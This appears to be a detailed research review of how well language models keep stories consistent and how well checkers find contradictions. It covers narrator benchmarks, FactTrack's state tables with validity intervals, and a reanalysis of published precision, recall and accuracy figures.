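Li and colleagues found that two small open models from Alibaba had higher average entropy in passages with errors than over whole stories. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average was 1.28 bits per token in those passages and 1.14 overall, a difference of 12%. For Qwen3-4B, it was 1.28 and 1.07, a difference of 19%. They infer that models make more errors when they are uncertain, and recommend checking a story whenever entropy passes some threshold.

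Uncertainty may well cause some contradictions. A model that fails to track Elena's eye colour will split its probability between green and brown, and may pick the wrong one. But specific details have high entropy even when no contradiction is possible, as when a story first mentions Elena's eyes and any colour would do. Contradictions mostly involve such details, while the whole text includes long stretches of predictable wording, so contradictions would have higher entropy than the text as a whole even if uncertainty played no part in causing them. A fairer test would compare the entropy of the wrong eye colours with that of the eye colours the model repeated correctly.

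Only an intervention could provide evidence of cause. Researchers could pause the model at points of high entropy, make it look up the relevant fact, and see whether this reduces errors more than the same number of checks at random points.

An error detector based on entropy would also need a very low false-alarm rate, because errors are rare. Qwen3-4B averaged less than one reported error per story of about 4,900 words, or roughly 245 sentences. Even a detector that caught every wrong sentence and flagged only one in ten of the others would raise about 25 false alarms per story.

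### Retelling a sound story

ConStory-Bench has no human-written stories for comparison, but an earlier study by Ahuja and colleagues does. They had 2024 models retell old tales, then ran one detector, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a verifier, on both the originals and the retellings.

In one task, models summarized 200 fairy tales in about 1,000 words each. The detector flagged a continuity error in 31% of the originals and in 45% of the summaries by GPT-4o, the lowest rate of any model. In the other task, models moved the 207 original tales from FlawedFictions to a modern setting. The detector flagged errors in 14% of the originals, 27% of the adaptations by Claude 3.5 Haiku, and 53% of those by GPT-4o-mini. The rates for the other models fell between those for Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

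Summaries often went wrong because they left out an event that later events depended on. In the tale of the sleeping dragon, each sentence of Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary was true to the original, but the summary didn't mention that the dragon woke up, so the dragon seems to be asleep while chasing the prince.

A summary has to leave out most of a tale, and a brief, undramatic event like the waking is easy to omit. Suppose a tale has ten such events and a model keeps each with a probability of 0.95. Only 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of its summaries will keep all ten. A model that rarely misjudges an event's importance can therefore still write many summaries that contradict themselves. Modern adaptations had a different problem, because something that suits a fairy tale, such as a talking horse, may be impossible in the new setting.

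The detector's mistakes make these rates less reliable. On the FlawedFictions tests, it wrongly reported errors in about 15% of the unaltered short stories and 31% of the unaltered long ones. Those figures almost match the 14% and 31% for the originals here, so most of the errors it reported in the originals are probably false alarms.

The detector raises fewer false alarms on short texts, which affects the two comparisons differently. The adaptations and their originals are both short, so false alarms should be about equally common in each. The summaries are much shorter than their originals, so comparing 45% with 31% probably understates the harm. A baseline near 14% would be fairer.

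To correct roughly for the detector's errors, we can estimate the share of stories that are really flawed as (o − f)/(r − f), where o is the share of all stories it flags, r is the share of flawed stories it flags, and f is the share of sound stories it flags. On short stories, r was 0.63. With f at 0.14, an estimated 27% of the adaptations by Claude 3.5 Haiku are flawed, as are 80% of those by GPT-4o-mini and 63% of the summaries by GPT-4o.

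These estimates assume that the detector works as well on machine-written retellings as it did on old tales with planted errors. That is doubtful for the adaptations, because the detector already misreads genre conventions as errors, and magic in a modern city creates more chances for that mistake. Even so, the increase over the originals is too large to dismiss, at least for GPT-4o-mini. How often current models make these mistakes is unknown.

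### Telling a story to someone who pushes back

A model that writes alone chooses every event and can avoid those that would lead to contradictions. In an interactive story, a player decides what the main character attempts. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested models as narrators of such stories. Its test, NCP-Bench, has 100 settings taken from film synopses.

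A second LLM plays the main character and tries to break the story, for example by rushing ahead in the plot or accusing someone without evidence. A third, the auditor, keeps a fact ledger listing everything currently true in the story. The ledger starts with about 17 facts on average. Each setting also has fixed plot rules; for example, an alliance must come before its betrayal.

1. The player writes one action, having seen only the story so far.
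2. The narrator writes what happens.
3. The auditor lists the facts that the reply adds and those that it ends.
4. The auditor compares the reply with the ledger, the plot rules and the player's action. If it finds a conflict, it checks again, and a confirmed conflict ends the run.
5. If there is no conflict, the auditor adds the new facts to the ledger. It marks the ended facts as no longer true, so that they don't count against later turns.

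According to the first ledger in the *Iron Man* setting, Tony Stark has not started building any armour. If the player's first action is to put on the armour and fly away, a narrator that describes the thrusters igniting contradicts the ledger. But ignoring the action counts as a conflict with the player, so the narrator has to acknowledge the attempt and explain why it fails.

The best narrator, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, got through 20 turns without a conflict in 42% of its runs. If the risk were the same at every turn, that would mean about a 4% chance of a conflict per turn. The next table shows how the six models did with a limit of 100 turns.

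| Narrator | Average turns | Runs with a fact conflict | Share of plot covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 40% | 9.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 64% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 16.8 | 68% | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 55% | 15.4% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 65% | 12.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 66% | 10.3% |

GPT-5.2 lasted twice as long as DeepSeek-V3.2 but covered less of the plot. In its *Iron Man* run, it lasted 73 turns but completed only one of 13 plot steps. Like a short story, a long one in which little happens establishes few facts that the model could later contradict.

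Some of the conflicts would probably not bother a reader. In the *Alien* setting, the ledger listed Dallas as on the bridge, but the narrator then put him in a doorway and said he was not on the bridge. The auditor counted this as a conflict because the narrator never explained how Dallas got there, although a reader could take it as a surprise entrance. A run of *Zombieland* had a clearer conflict, in which the narrator said Tallahassee and Columbus had driven together for days when, according to the ledger, they had not yet met.

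Human experts who reviewed 100 of GPT-4o-mini's results disputed only four of the fact conflicts. When Ma and colleagues had three models audit the same narrator, the share of runs with a fact conflict stayed between 60% and 67%. The choice of auditor therefore makes little difference to the failure rate, though all three follow the same strict rules.

The setting is harsher than solo writing because the narrator cannot plan the story in advance or revise an earlier turn, and one confirmed conflict ends the run. Some conflicts, such as ignoring the player, are not continuity errors. The 42% is therefore not comparable with a CED, and it doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 would contradict itself in most of the stories it writes alone.

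The player's hostility explains only part of the difficulty. With a cooperative player, GPT-4o-mini lasted 46 turns on average, up from 22 with the hostile one, and 19 of its 100 runs ended without a conflict, up from five. But 56% of the runs still had a fact conflict, compared with 60% with the hostile player. To show that the task is possible, one of the researchers narrated *Iron Man* against the hostile player and completed the plot in 19 turns without a conflict, though this was only one film and the researcher knew how the test worked.

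Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Stories Evolve*, used a milder player, which picks its next action from options the narrator offers, in stories of up to 20 steps. They count a contradiction only if the text establishes a fact, later establishes an incompatible fact about the same time in the story, and neither states nor clearly implies a change that would reconcile them. Under this rule, Dallas's appearance in the doorway might not count as a contradiction.

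If a model fails to continue a story after step 8, for example, the story counts as free of contradictions up to that point and as unknown afterwards, so the model gets no credit for steps it never wrote. By this measure, larger models were mainly better at continuing a story, not reliably better at keeping it consistent.

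## How does a state table find a contradiction?

A state table records facts about a story's characters, objects and places, together with the stretch of story time over which each fact holds. Suppose Eva walks into a bookshop, buys a book and leaves. If story time runs from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end, the table might look like this:

| Person or thing | Attribute | Value | From | Until |
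|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eva | location | in the store | 4/9 | 5/9 |
| Eva | location | outside the store | 5/9 | open |
| the book | owner | the store | 0 | 5/9 |
| the book | owner | Eva | 5/9 | open |

Two rows contradict each other if they describe the same attribute of the same person or thing, give values that cannot both be true, and overlap in time. No two rows in this table contradict each other. Eva has two locations, but the first ends when the second begins. If a later scene has her standing at the till at 7/9 without having returned there, the new row overlaps with the second one and a program can report the pair. Filling in the table correctly is harder than this check, which only compares cells.

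### Mistaking change for contradiction

Without the last two columns, Eva's two locations would contradict each other, and so would the book's two owners. Sclar and colleagues used a checker that doesn't track times as a baseline for FlawedFictions. It uses an entailment model, a small model trained to classify one sentence as supporting, contradicting or neutral towards another. The checker compares every sentence of a story with every other, in both orders, and reports an error if any pair seems contradictory.

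Its accuracy was 0.53 on the short stories and 0.48 on the long ones, about the same as guessing. Its CEEval-Full scores were 0.04 and 0.00. A score of 0.04 means that it correctly identified at most 18 of the 207 short stories that had no continuity error.

Even a very small error rate can produce this result. A story of 37 sentences has 1,332 ordered pairs. If the entailment model wrongly reported a contradiction in one pair out of 500, independently each time, it would raise at least one false alarm in 93% of stories with no contradictions. Real stories also contain many pairs that look contradictory out of context, because characters die, move house or change their minds.

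In *FACTTRACK*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2024) extracted about 857,000 pairs of facts from 50 machine-written story outlines and had GPT-4 judge a sample of them without information about when each fact applied. They estimate that 3% of the pairs, or about 500 per outline, are contradictory. Yet they expect an outline to contain only three to five clear contradictions, plus several dozen partial ones. One contradiction can produce several conflicting pairs, but many of the 500 are probably just facts that changed during the story.

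### How FactTrack works

FactTrack, Lyu and colleagues' checker, gives every fact a validity interval, the part of the story during which the fact is true. With GPT-4 as its language model, it flagged more convincing contradictions than GPT-4 did when judging directly. It works on story outlines of about 2,500 words, which have three main events, each divided into three parts that are divided into three again.

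FactTrack assigns each event a time based on its place in the outline. The whole story runs from 0 to 1, and the parts of an event split its time equally. If an event runs from l to r and has k parts, part i runs from l + (i − 1)(r − l)/k to l + i(r − l)/k. In a story with three main events of three parts each, the second part of the second main event runs from 4/9 to 5/9.

1. A language model splits the event into pre-facts, which are true until the event changes them, and post-facts, which are true once it is over. When Eva buys the book and leaves, the pre-facts are that she is in the store and doesn't own the book. The post-facts are that she is outside and owns it. A fact that stays true throughout the event counts as both a pre-fact and a post-fact.
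2. Each fact gets a default interval. For an event that runs from l to r, a pre-fact holds over (−∞, l] and a post-fact over [r, ∞). In other words, a post-fact holds for the rest of the story, and a pre-fact for everything before the event.
3. FactTrack shortens these intervals by comparing facts of the same kind. If two post-facts contradict each other, the earlier one ends where the later one begins. If two pre-facts do, the later one reaches back only to the point where the earlier one ends.
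4. FactTrack compares post-facts of earlier events with pre-facts of later ones. Let the pre-fact hold over (l₁, r₁] and the post-fact over [l₂, r₂). If the two facts contradict each other, FactTrack flags them when

   l₁ ≤ l₂ ≤ r₁ ≤ r₂

5. If there is no flag, the new facts enter the table and shorten the intervals of older ones where necessary.

The condition in step 4 requires that the pre-fact already holds when the post-fact begins, at l₂, and that the post-fact still holds when the later event begins, at r₁. Lyu and colleagues considered looser kinds of overlap but chose this one because it produces fewer false alarms when the language model has split an event badly.

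### Eva goes back to the store

Suppose an outline has nine events of equal length. Eva enters the store in the fourth event, which runs from 3/9 to 4/9, and leaves in the fifth. She pays at the till in the eighth, which begins at 7/9, so that event has the pre-fact that she is in the store. The next table shows the intervals for this outline and for a second version in which she returns to the store in the sixth event.

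| Event | Fact | Kind | Without the return | With the return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: Eva enters | Eva is in the store | post-fact | [4/9, 5/9) | [4/9, 5/9) |
| 5: Eva leaves | Eva is outside | post-fact | [5/9, ∞) | [5/9, 6/9) |
| 6: Eva returns | Eva is in the store | post-fact | none | [6/9, ∞) |
| 8: Eva pays | Eva is in the store | pre-fact | (3/9, 7/9] | (5/9, 7/9] |

In the first version, the pre-fact of the eighth event reaches back to 3/9, because Eva had not entered before then. This pre-fact contradicts the post-fact that she is outside, and the condition 3/9 ≤ 5/9 ≤ 7/9 ≤ ∞ is true, so FactTrack flags the pair.

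In the second version, Eva returns at 6/9, which ends the fact that she is outside. The condition now requires 7/9 ≤ 6/9, which is false, so the flag disappears.

The return has the pre-fact that Eva is outside, which holds over (4/9, 5/9], while the fact that she is in the store holds over [4/9, 5/9). If the boundaries were exact ninths, the condition would be true and FactTrack would wrongly flag the return. Lyu and colleagues avoid this by leaving a gap of a millionth between neighbouring events, so that the old fact ends just before the return begins.

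Pre-facts also let FactTrack find contradictions that no two sentences state openly. In one outline, a character named Echo uncovers a conspiracy between a Dr. Kim and the government in an event that ends at 18/27. In a later event, which begins at 22/27, Echo decrypts some messages and learns that the government is involved in Dr. Kim's work. Echo presumably did not know this before then, and the language model recorded that as a pre-fact. This pre-fact contradicts the earlier discovery.

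### The entailment model's two thresholds

FactTrack stores facts as ordinary sentences, without separate columns for person and attribute. It can therefore record almost anything, but a program cannot tell by comparing cells that "Eva left the store" conflicts with "Eva is in the store". To save computation, a retrieval model first discards pairs of facts on unrelated subjects. An entailment model then gives each remaining pair a contradiction score from 0 to 1. Lyu and colleagues trained their entailment model further on about 18,700 pairs that GPT-4 had labelled.

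An entailment model scores how strongly two facts contradict each other. The score must be above 0.8 for one fact to mark the other as no longer true, but a score above 0.2359 is enough to flag a contradiction. Lyu and colleagues reason that missing a change does less harm than missing a contradiction. At the lower threshold, the model had 60% precision and 60% recall on pairs of facts, measured against GPT-4's labels.

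The difference between the thresholds can cause false alarms. Suppose the entailment model gives "Eva is in the store" and "Eva is at home" a score of 0.5. When Eva goes home, the first fact doesn't end, because 0.5 is below the 0.8 threshold for ending a fact. If a later event requires her to be at home, FactTrack compares that requirement with the old fact and flags a contradiction, because 0.5 is high enough for a flag.

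The default intervals carry a similar risk because every fact holds until another fact ends it. This suits a lasting fact such as a scar, but not a passing one such as a mood. In another outline, an owner and a pet called Whiskers laugh over old photographs, and later the owner says a tearful goodbye. FactTrack flagged the tearful goodbye as a contradiction because it had not recorded that the laughter had ended.

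### Logic and graphs

Other checkers replace the entailment model with formal rules. *Identifying plot holes in narrative stories by simulating events* (Davids, 2022) uses epistemic logic, which represents what each character knows. For example, a woman who doesn't know whether a letter is in the desk or the safe has two possible worlds, one for each place. If she sees someone lock the letter in the safe, only that world remains, but if she is out of the room when it happens, both remain. If she still goes straight to the safe for the letter, a checker can report that she is acting on knowledge she doesn't have. Because the checker derives this result from its rules, the result is correct whenever the rules and the input are correct.

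Sclar and colleagues point out that Davids's method requires events in structured form, so it cannot work on just any story. *Can LLMs Generate Good Stories?* (2025) describes a similar weakness in symbolic story planners, which are programs that construct plots from logical rules. Someone has to specify each story world by hand, which takes a great deal of engineering.

In *Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025), a language model translates each sentence of a story into a logical statement, and a symbolic reasoner uses the statements to answer questions. If an answer is wrong, another part of the system learns the missing rule from the story and the correct answer. The stories come from bAbI, a collection of artificial tests in very plain sentences, so they are much easier to translate than a novel.

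A knowledge graph holds the same kind of information as a table. Its nodes are characters, objects and places, and its edges are the relations between them, such as "is in" between Eva and the store. *Narrative World Model* (Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues, 2026) attaches a supporting passage to every edge, along with the range of chapters in which the relation holds. To find where a ring is in chapter 30, a program takes the latest edge that is valid in that chapter, even if the story last mentioned the ring in chapter 4. If the author rewrites chapter 4, the program extracts that chapter's facts again and cancels the later edges that depended on the old version.

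Saifullah and colleagues' graph also records who knows what, when the reader learns of an event, and which promises to the reader are still unfulfilled. Tracking these promises would help with abandoned plot elements, which a checker cannot find by comparing two facts. They tested the graph on 176 questions about five serialized books, where each question requires evidence from at least two chapters. Graphiti, a general-purpose graph that also has validity intervals, missed 64 questions that their graph answered. In all 64 cases, the evidence retrieved from Graphiti lacked the necessary fact.

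The checker must also find the right fact in the record. In a test by Saifullah and colleagues, a model answered 90% of questions correctly when it received entries chosen for each question, but only 36% when it received the whole record cut to a fixed length, mostly because the cut had removed the entry it needed. The test measured question answering, not the detection of contradictions, but a checker that overlooks the relevant entry will miss the contradiction too.

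### Names, flashbacks and lies

A program can compare two rows correctly only if it has identified them as describing the same person. *Story Ribbons* (2025), which uses language models to draw diagrams of novels, reports that the models often fail at first to recognise Jane, Jane Bennet and Miss Bennet as one character. A checker that treats these names as different people will miss contradictions between their rows, and it will report false contradictions if it merges two different people. *Beyond Linear Context* (2026) describes a system that merges two names only if a quotation from the novel supports the merge.

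In *NS-ST-GraphRAG*, Lin (2026) built a graph of *Dream of the Red Chamber*, an 18th-century Chinese novel with about 400 named characters, one of whom is called Fengjie, Sister Feng and the Second Mistress Lian. Lin's design merges names into one character only if they occur together in at least one scene and do not imply conflicting family relations. It also rejects extracted relations that break rules of kinship, such as conflicting claims about a character's parents.

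These rules suit Lin's purpose, which is to answer questions about a novel that is presumably consistent, but they could be harmful in a continuity checker. If an author really has given a character two fathers, a rule that discards one of them as an extraction error removes the contradiction that the checker should report.

Flashbacks are a problem for any table that takes its times from the order of telling. Suppose a grandfather dies in chapter 3, and chapter 10 goes back to his youth. FactTrack would treat chapter 10 as later and flag a contradiction because he is alive. Lyu and colleagues leave stories told out of order to future work. Saifullah and colleagues record the order of events separately from the order in which the reader learns of them. Lin's graph likewise gives each event both a chapter number and a position in story time. A language model works out that position by placing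 the event before, after or during others whose order is clear.

A language model can get even the chapter number wrong. In a small trial on another Chinese novel, *Camel Xiangzi*, Lin's model extracted 31 relations from chapters 1, 12 and 23. It assigned all of them to chapter 1, which was wrong for 27. A program could correct this automatically because it had a record of which chapter it had supplied, but it has no such record for story time.

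The table needs another column to record who believes or claims each fact, so that it can handle mistaken beliefs and lies, such as Halvor's bluff about the white bear. To fill in that column, a model has to keep track of what each character knows. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?*, published in January 2026, found that most of the leading models it tested did little better than chance at this.

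### Facts that fit no column

Stories leave many facts unstated. *PASTA* (Ghosh, Koupaee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a woman who unlocks a door and therefore has a key. If she is locked out in the next scene because she has never owned a key, a table that holds only stated facts will have no row that conflicts with the new scene. Ghosh and colleagues collected more than 10,000 such inferences from people who had read five-sentence stories. These readers could usually have listed several for each story, so a complete table for a novel would be very large.

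Other sentences are ambiguous. In one outline, FactTrack recorded that some mysterious buildings "are connected to each other" and later that there was no discernible connection between them. Lyu and colleagues attribute the resulting false alarm to the word "connected", which can describe a physical link or a hidden one.

A table could store every reading of an ambiguous sentence. *NRR-Phi* (2026) used three chatbots to propose readings of 20 sentences with ambiguous vocabulary or grammar, and they offered slightly more than two per sentence on average. But ten sentences with two readings each allow 1,024 versions of the table.

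Rules and motives are harder still. "Magic never works on a Sunday" applies to every spell in the book, but a conflict with a particular spell can be found only if the table also records the day it was cast. FactTrack compares facts two at a time, so it can miss contradictions that involve three, like the one about Dr Watson's wound. A logical reasoner could find this contradiction if all three facts had been extracted.

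The state table in *EvolvingWorld* (2026) has no fixed columns, so it can describe each character in whatever terms suit the book. The system uses later scenes to decide whether a character has changed. For example, if an idle student reflects on a failure, a later scene of sustained effort confirms that the student has become hard-working. This is a sensible way to read a finished novel but risky for finding continuity errors, because an author who forgot that the student was lazy would write the same later scene, and the table would record the mistake as growth.

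### How accurately do models fill in the table?

*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (October 2026) used a model to extract the main events from machine-written stories and label the kinds of change each event caused. Three people checked the results for 30 stories, and a majority accepted 91.9% of the events. Agreement on the labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The 91.9% figure measures precision, so it doesn't show how many events the model left out.

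Novels seem harder. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) uses questions about characters and objects whose state changes during a novel. Each question had to have an objective answer at every point in the book, and only 55% of the initial questions passed checking, some after rewriting. The system in *Beyond Linear Context* rejected 164 quotations and 91 relations during one rebuild of a novel's graph.

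*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a related task. Five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, turned descriptions of nine simple games into formal models that list the possible states and what each action changes. Of the 135 results, 134 passed a check for internal consistency, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The average F1 for structure was 0.37, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest at 0.50.

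Those scores probably understate what the models can do, because Djaffal and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning, and because F1 also drops when a model divides a game into states in a sensible but different way. Still, games have explicit rules, which novels mostly lack. The result is good evidence that a well-formed table can still describe the wrong situation.

Errors in individual rows compound because a checker needs both conflicting facts to detect a contradiction. If each row has a 92% chance of being correct, both are correct in 85% of cases. If the entailment model then recognises 60% of real conflicts, as FactTrack's did, the checker finds about half of them. It has more than one chance to find a contradiction that shows up in several places. A wrong row can also cause several false alarms, because the checker treats it as true until another fact ends it.

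A single wrong label can also hide an error. In the outline without the return, suppose Eva eats lunch at home between 6/9 and 7/9. "Eva is at home" is true throughout lunch, so it should count as both a pre-fact and a post-fact. If the language model lists it only as a pre-fact, the pre-fact that she is in the store at 7/9 extends back only to 6/9. The condition then requires 6/9 ≤ 5/9, which is false, so FactTrack no longer flags her appearance at the till.

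Some systems require an exact quotation from the text for every row and check that it appears there. This catches invented evidence but not misread evidence. In one of FactTrack's false alarms, an event ends with two fugitives who "must find a new place to hide". The language model recorded that they had found one, so FactTrack flagged a later event in which they were still searching. Lyu and colleagues attribute the false alarm to the entailment model, but the language model's misreading seems at least as much to blame. A quotation check would have missed this error because the quoted words do appear in the outline.

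## Do state tables beat asking the model directly?

Filling in a state table takes many model calls and introduces errors, so it is worth doing only if it finds contradictions better than asking the model directly. The only published comparison on story material appears to be from 2024, and the state table did slightly better. However, a language model graded the results, and a second test by the same researchers, on short documents, gave results close to chance. No published comparison seems to use stories with planted errors and a current model.

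### FactTrack against GPT-4

Lyu and colleagues compared FactTrack with direct judgment on 90 story outlines of 39 events each, written by LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a small open model from 2023. Both methods had to report pairs of events that contradict each other. For direct judgment, GPT-4 read the whole outline and reasoned step by step before listing pairs. In FactTrack, GPT-4 or LLaMA2-7B only split the events into facts, and smaller models compared the facts.

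Lyu and colleagues had no answer key, so they first tried to create one by paying people $15 an hour to spend 30 minutes on each outline. The annotators had trouble with the format, half an hour was too short, and some of them had GPT-4 do the work. The researchers ended up using GPT-4 to score each reported pair of events from 1 to 5, once after it read only the two events and once after it read the whole outline.

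| Method | Score, two events only | Score, whole outline |
|---|---|---|
| FactTrack with GPT-4, top 300 pairs | 2.599 | 3.133 |
| FactTrack with LLaMA2-7B, top 300 pairs | 2.393 | 2.777 |
| Direct judgment by GPT-4, all 298 pairs | 2.355 | 2.859 |
| FactTrack with LLaMA2-7B, 500 random pairs | 1.836 | 2.046 |
| Direct judgment by GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.556 | 1.902 |
| LLaMA2-7B comparing two events at a time | 1.452 | 1.640 |
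| Pairs of events picked at random | 1.419 | 1.620 |

FactTrack led direct prompting by 0.24 and 0.27 points when both used GPT-4. Each score has a 95% margin of error of 0.12 to 0.16, so the margin for the difference is about 0.2. Both leads are only slightly larger than that, and the true margin is wider because pairs from the same outline are not independent.

LLaMA2-7B did hardly better than chance when it compared events two at a time, but as part of FactTrack it roughly matched GPT-4's direct judgment. However, FactTrack's entailment model was trained on GPT-4's labels, so much of the judging came indirectly from GPT-4.

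### Reasons to discount the lead

FactTrack with GPT-4 flagged 8,883 pairs as contradictory, or about 99 per outline, where three to five clear contradictions were expected. Asking GPT-4 directly produced about three pairs per outline. To compare similar numbers of pairs, Lyu and colleagues ranked FactTrack's pairs by the entailment model's score and graded only the top 300. The table therefore compares the highest-scoring 3% of FactTrack's pairs with all the pairs GPT-4 reported when asked directly.

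The ranking makes a large difference. For the LLaMA2-7B version, the top 300 pairs averaged 2.393, while a random sample averaged 1.836, well below GPT-4's direct judgment. Ranking is an advantage of the method because it gives an editor a list with the likeliest errors at the top. But a model can also attach a confidence to each contradiction it reports, and GPT-4 was not asked to do so.

The grading was not neutral either. It favoured FactTrack because the entailment model that chose which of FactTrack's pairs GPT-4 would grade had been trained on GPT-4's verdicts. GPT-4 might also favour the pairs it had reported itself, which would bias the comparison the other way.

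The instructions for direct judgment also told GPT-4 to expect at least 20 contradictory or possibly contradictory pairs per outline, several times the number of clear contradictions that Lyu and colleagues expect. A model that tries to meet such a target will include doubtful cases. GPT-4 reported far fewer pairs than that, but when it graded them, it still gave about 35% the lowest score.

Finally, the score doesn't measure contradiction alone, because the grader had to rate redundancy and factual inconsistency together with one number. Two events that repeat each other can therefore score highly without contradicting each other. For example, the two events in FactTrack's false alarm about the fugitives looking for a hiding place are almost word for word the same. Lyu and colleagues count it as a mistake, but the grader could fairly have given it a 5 under these instructions.

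### The appendix has different numbers

Lyu and colleagues also publish how many pairs received each score, and averages recalculated from those counts differ from the reported ones. For direct judgment by GPT-4, the recalculated averages are 2.17 and 2.47, while the reported averages are 2.355 and 2.859. For FactTrack with GPT-4, recalculating gives the same two numbers as reported but with the columns swapped, so the average is 3.133 when the grader saw only the two events and 2.599 when it saw the whole outline.

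The order of the columns matters a lot. The next table shows the share of reported pairs that scored 4 or 5, first with the columns as printed in FactTrack's appendix and then with them swapped.

| What the grader read | Direct judgment | FactTrack, as printed | FactTrack, columns exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two events only | 15.5% | 41.0% | 27.1% |
| Whole outline | 26.8% | 27.1% | 41.0% |

The whole-outline grades are more relevant because a passage elsewhere in the story may reconcile two events that seem to conflict. If the appendix is right, the two methods are level on those grades, and FactTrack's 0.13 lead in average score could be chance. If the main table is right, FactTrack is clearly ahead. The main table is probably right, because every other method scored higher when the grader saw the whole outline, and the appendix's figures would make FactTrack with GPT-4 the only exception.

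Lyu and colleagues use the same counts for a rough estimate of precision and recall. They treat a score of 4 or 5 as a real contradiction and assume five contradictions per outline, or 450 in total. Direct judgment then has a precision of 0.15 and a recall of 0.10, compared with 0.41 and 0.27 for FactTrack. Both sets of figures come from the two-events grades, so if the columns are swapped, FactTrack's drop to 0.27 and 0.18. Either way, both methods missed most of the assumed contradictions, though FactTrack's other 8,583 reports may include some of them.

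### Which part of FactTrack helps?

Lyu and colleagues ran FactTrack with parts removed or replaced to find out what each component contributes. Their version without splitting events into facts is the same as the baseline in which GPT-4 judges directly, so the drop in score from 2.599 to 2.355 measures the effect of all of FactTrack, including the entailment model and the ranking. They conclude from this drop that splitting is critical, but the comparison doesn't show how much splitting contributes on its own.

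The test of time tracking is a proper one. In the reduced version, no fact ever expires. The average score was 2.380 without tracking and 2.412 with it when the grader saw two events, and 2.364 and 2.386 when it saw the whole outline. Gains of 0.03 and 0.02 are far too small to distinguish from zero. (The full version's 2.412 matches neither FactTrack score in the main comparison, so this test must have used a different sample of pairs.)

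That is surprising for a method built around validity intervals. Without them, ordinary changes in a story look like contradictions, so removing them should produce many false alarms and a clearly lower score. One possible explanation is that the full version also rarely marks a fact as ended, because its threshold for doing so is high.

Using a better model to judge whether two facts conflict helped much more than time tracking did. Replacing the entailment model with GPT-4, given a few worked examples, raised the two-events score from 1.836 to 2.212. LLaMA2-7B with the same kind of examples reached 2.186. The gains were smaller with the whole outline in view, about 0.15 to 0.17, but still several times the effect of time tracking. Lyu and colleagues used a small model to compare facts to save money, and this step was evidently a weak point. Current models are much cheaper at the same level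 of ability, so a new version could afford to use one for this step.

### Short documents with an answer key

Lyu and colleagues also tested FactTrack on CONTRADOC, a labelled set by Li, Raheja and Kumar of 449 documents with contradictions and 442 without. They compared using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to answer yes or no directly with using it to split the text into facts for FactTrack. The direct answers had a precision of 89%, a recall of 6% and an F1 of 10%, compared with 53%, 63% and 57% for FactTrack.

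Judged by F1, this is a huge win for the table. The number of documents behind each percentage gives a different picture. A recall of 5.57% on 449 documents means 25 hits, and a precision of 89.29% then means three false alarms. For FactTrack, the figures work out at 282 hits and 253 false alarms. The accuracies are

direct judgment: (25 + 439) / 891 = 0.521

FactTrack: (282 + 189) / 891 = 0.529

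Both are close to the 0.504 that a program would get by always answering "yes". That program's F1 would be 0.67, ten points higher than FactTrack's.

FactTrack reported a contradiction in 63% of the contradictory documents and 57% of the sound ones. That gap is small enough to be due to chance, so a "yes" from FactTrack is almost no evidence of a contradiction. When asked directly, GPT-4o-mini was right 25 of the 28 times it answered "yes", but it missed 424 contradictions.

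CONTRADOC doesn't suit FactTrack well. FactTrack treated every sentence as an event and used the sentence's position in the text as the event's time, but news reports often start with the outcome and then go back to the beginning. More than two-thirds of the contradictory documents are news or Wikipedia articles. In 73 of the contradictory documents (about a sixth), both halves of the contradiction are in the same sentence, where a method that compares separate events cannot find it.

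The large number of comparisons also raises the false-alarm rate here. A sound document has about 660 pairs of sentences, so if each pair independently had a 1 in 780 chance of being wrongly flagged, that would be enough to produce FactTrack's false-alarm rate of 57%.

### A better question to the model

Direct judgment was also at a disadvantage because GPT-4o-mini had to answer with only a yes or no. In a 2023 study by Li, Raheja and Kumar, GPT-4 found only 8% of the contradictory documents when it had to answer yes or no, but 39% when it also had to quote its evidence. When the instructions stated that the document contained a contradiction and asked for the five most suspicious sentences, the planted sentence was among them 70% of the time, so GPT-4 could evidently find many contradictions that it would not report without being told they were there.

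*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, from January 2026, reports better results for GPT-4o on the same documents. In the version with self-criticism, the model reviews its first answer and changes it if it is not confident.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
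| GPT-4o-mini, yes or no | 0.52 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| FactTrack with GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4, yes or no | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.16 | under 0.01 |
| GPT-4, with evidence | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o, with evidence | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o, with evidence and self-criticism | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.14 |

GPT-4o is a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, so the last two rows don't show that direct judgment would beat FactTrack with the same model. But a second look at the answer, which takes one more call, can reduce false alarms from 40% to 14% without a state table. This doesn't work for every model, since the same procedure cut the recall of LLaMA3.2-90B, an open model, from 62% to 27%.

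A state table is supposed to help by putting the two conflicting statements together, so the model doesn't have to search for them. Li, Raheja and Kumar also found that when GPT-4 was shown one of the two conflicting sentences, it identified the other one 77% of the time. That is only a little better than the 70% it managed when it was told only that a contradiction existed, although the two tasks are not quite the same. The search may therefore not be the main difficulty in documents of at most 2,200 tokens, though it could easily be in a novel.

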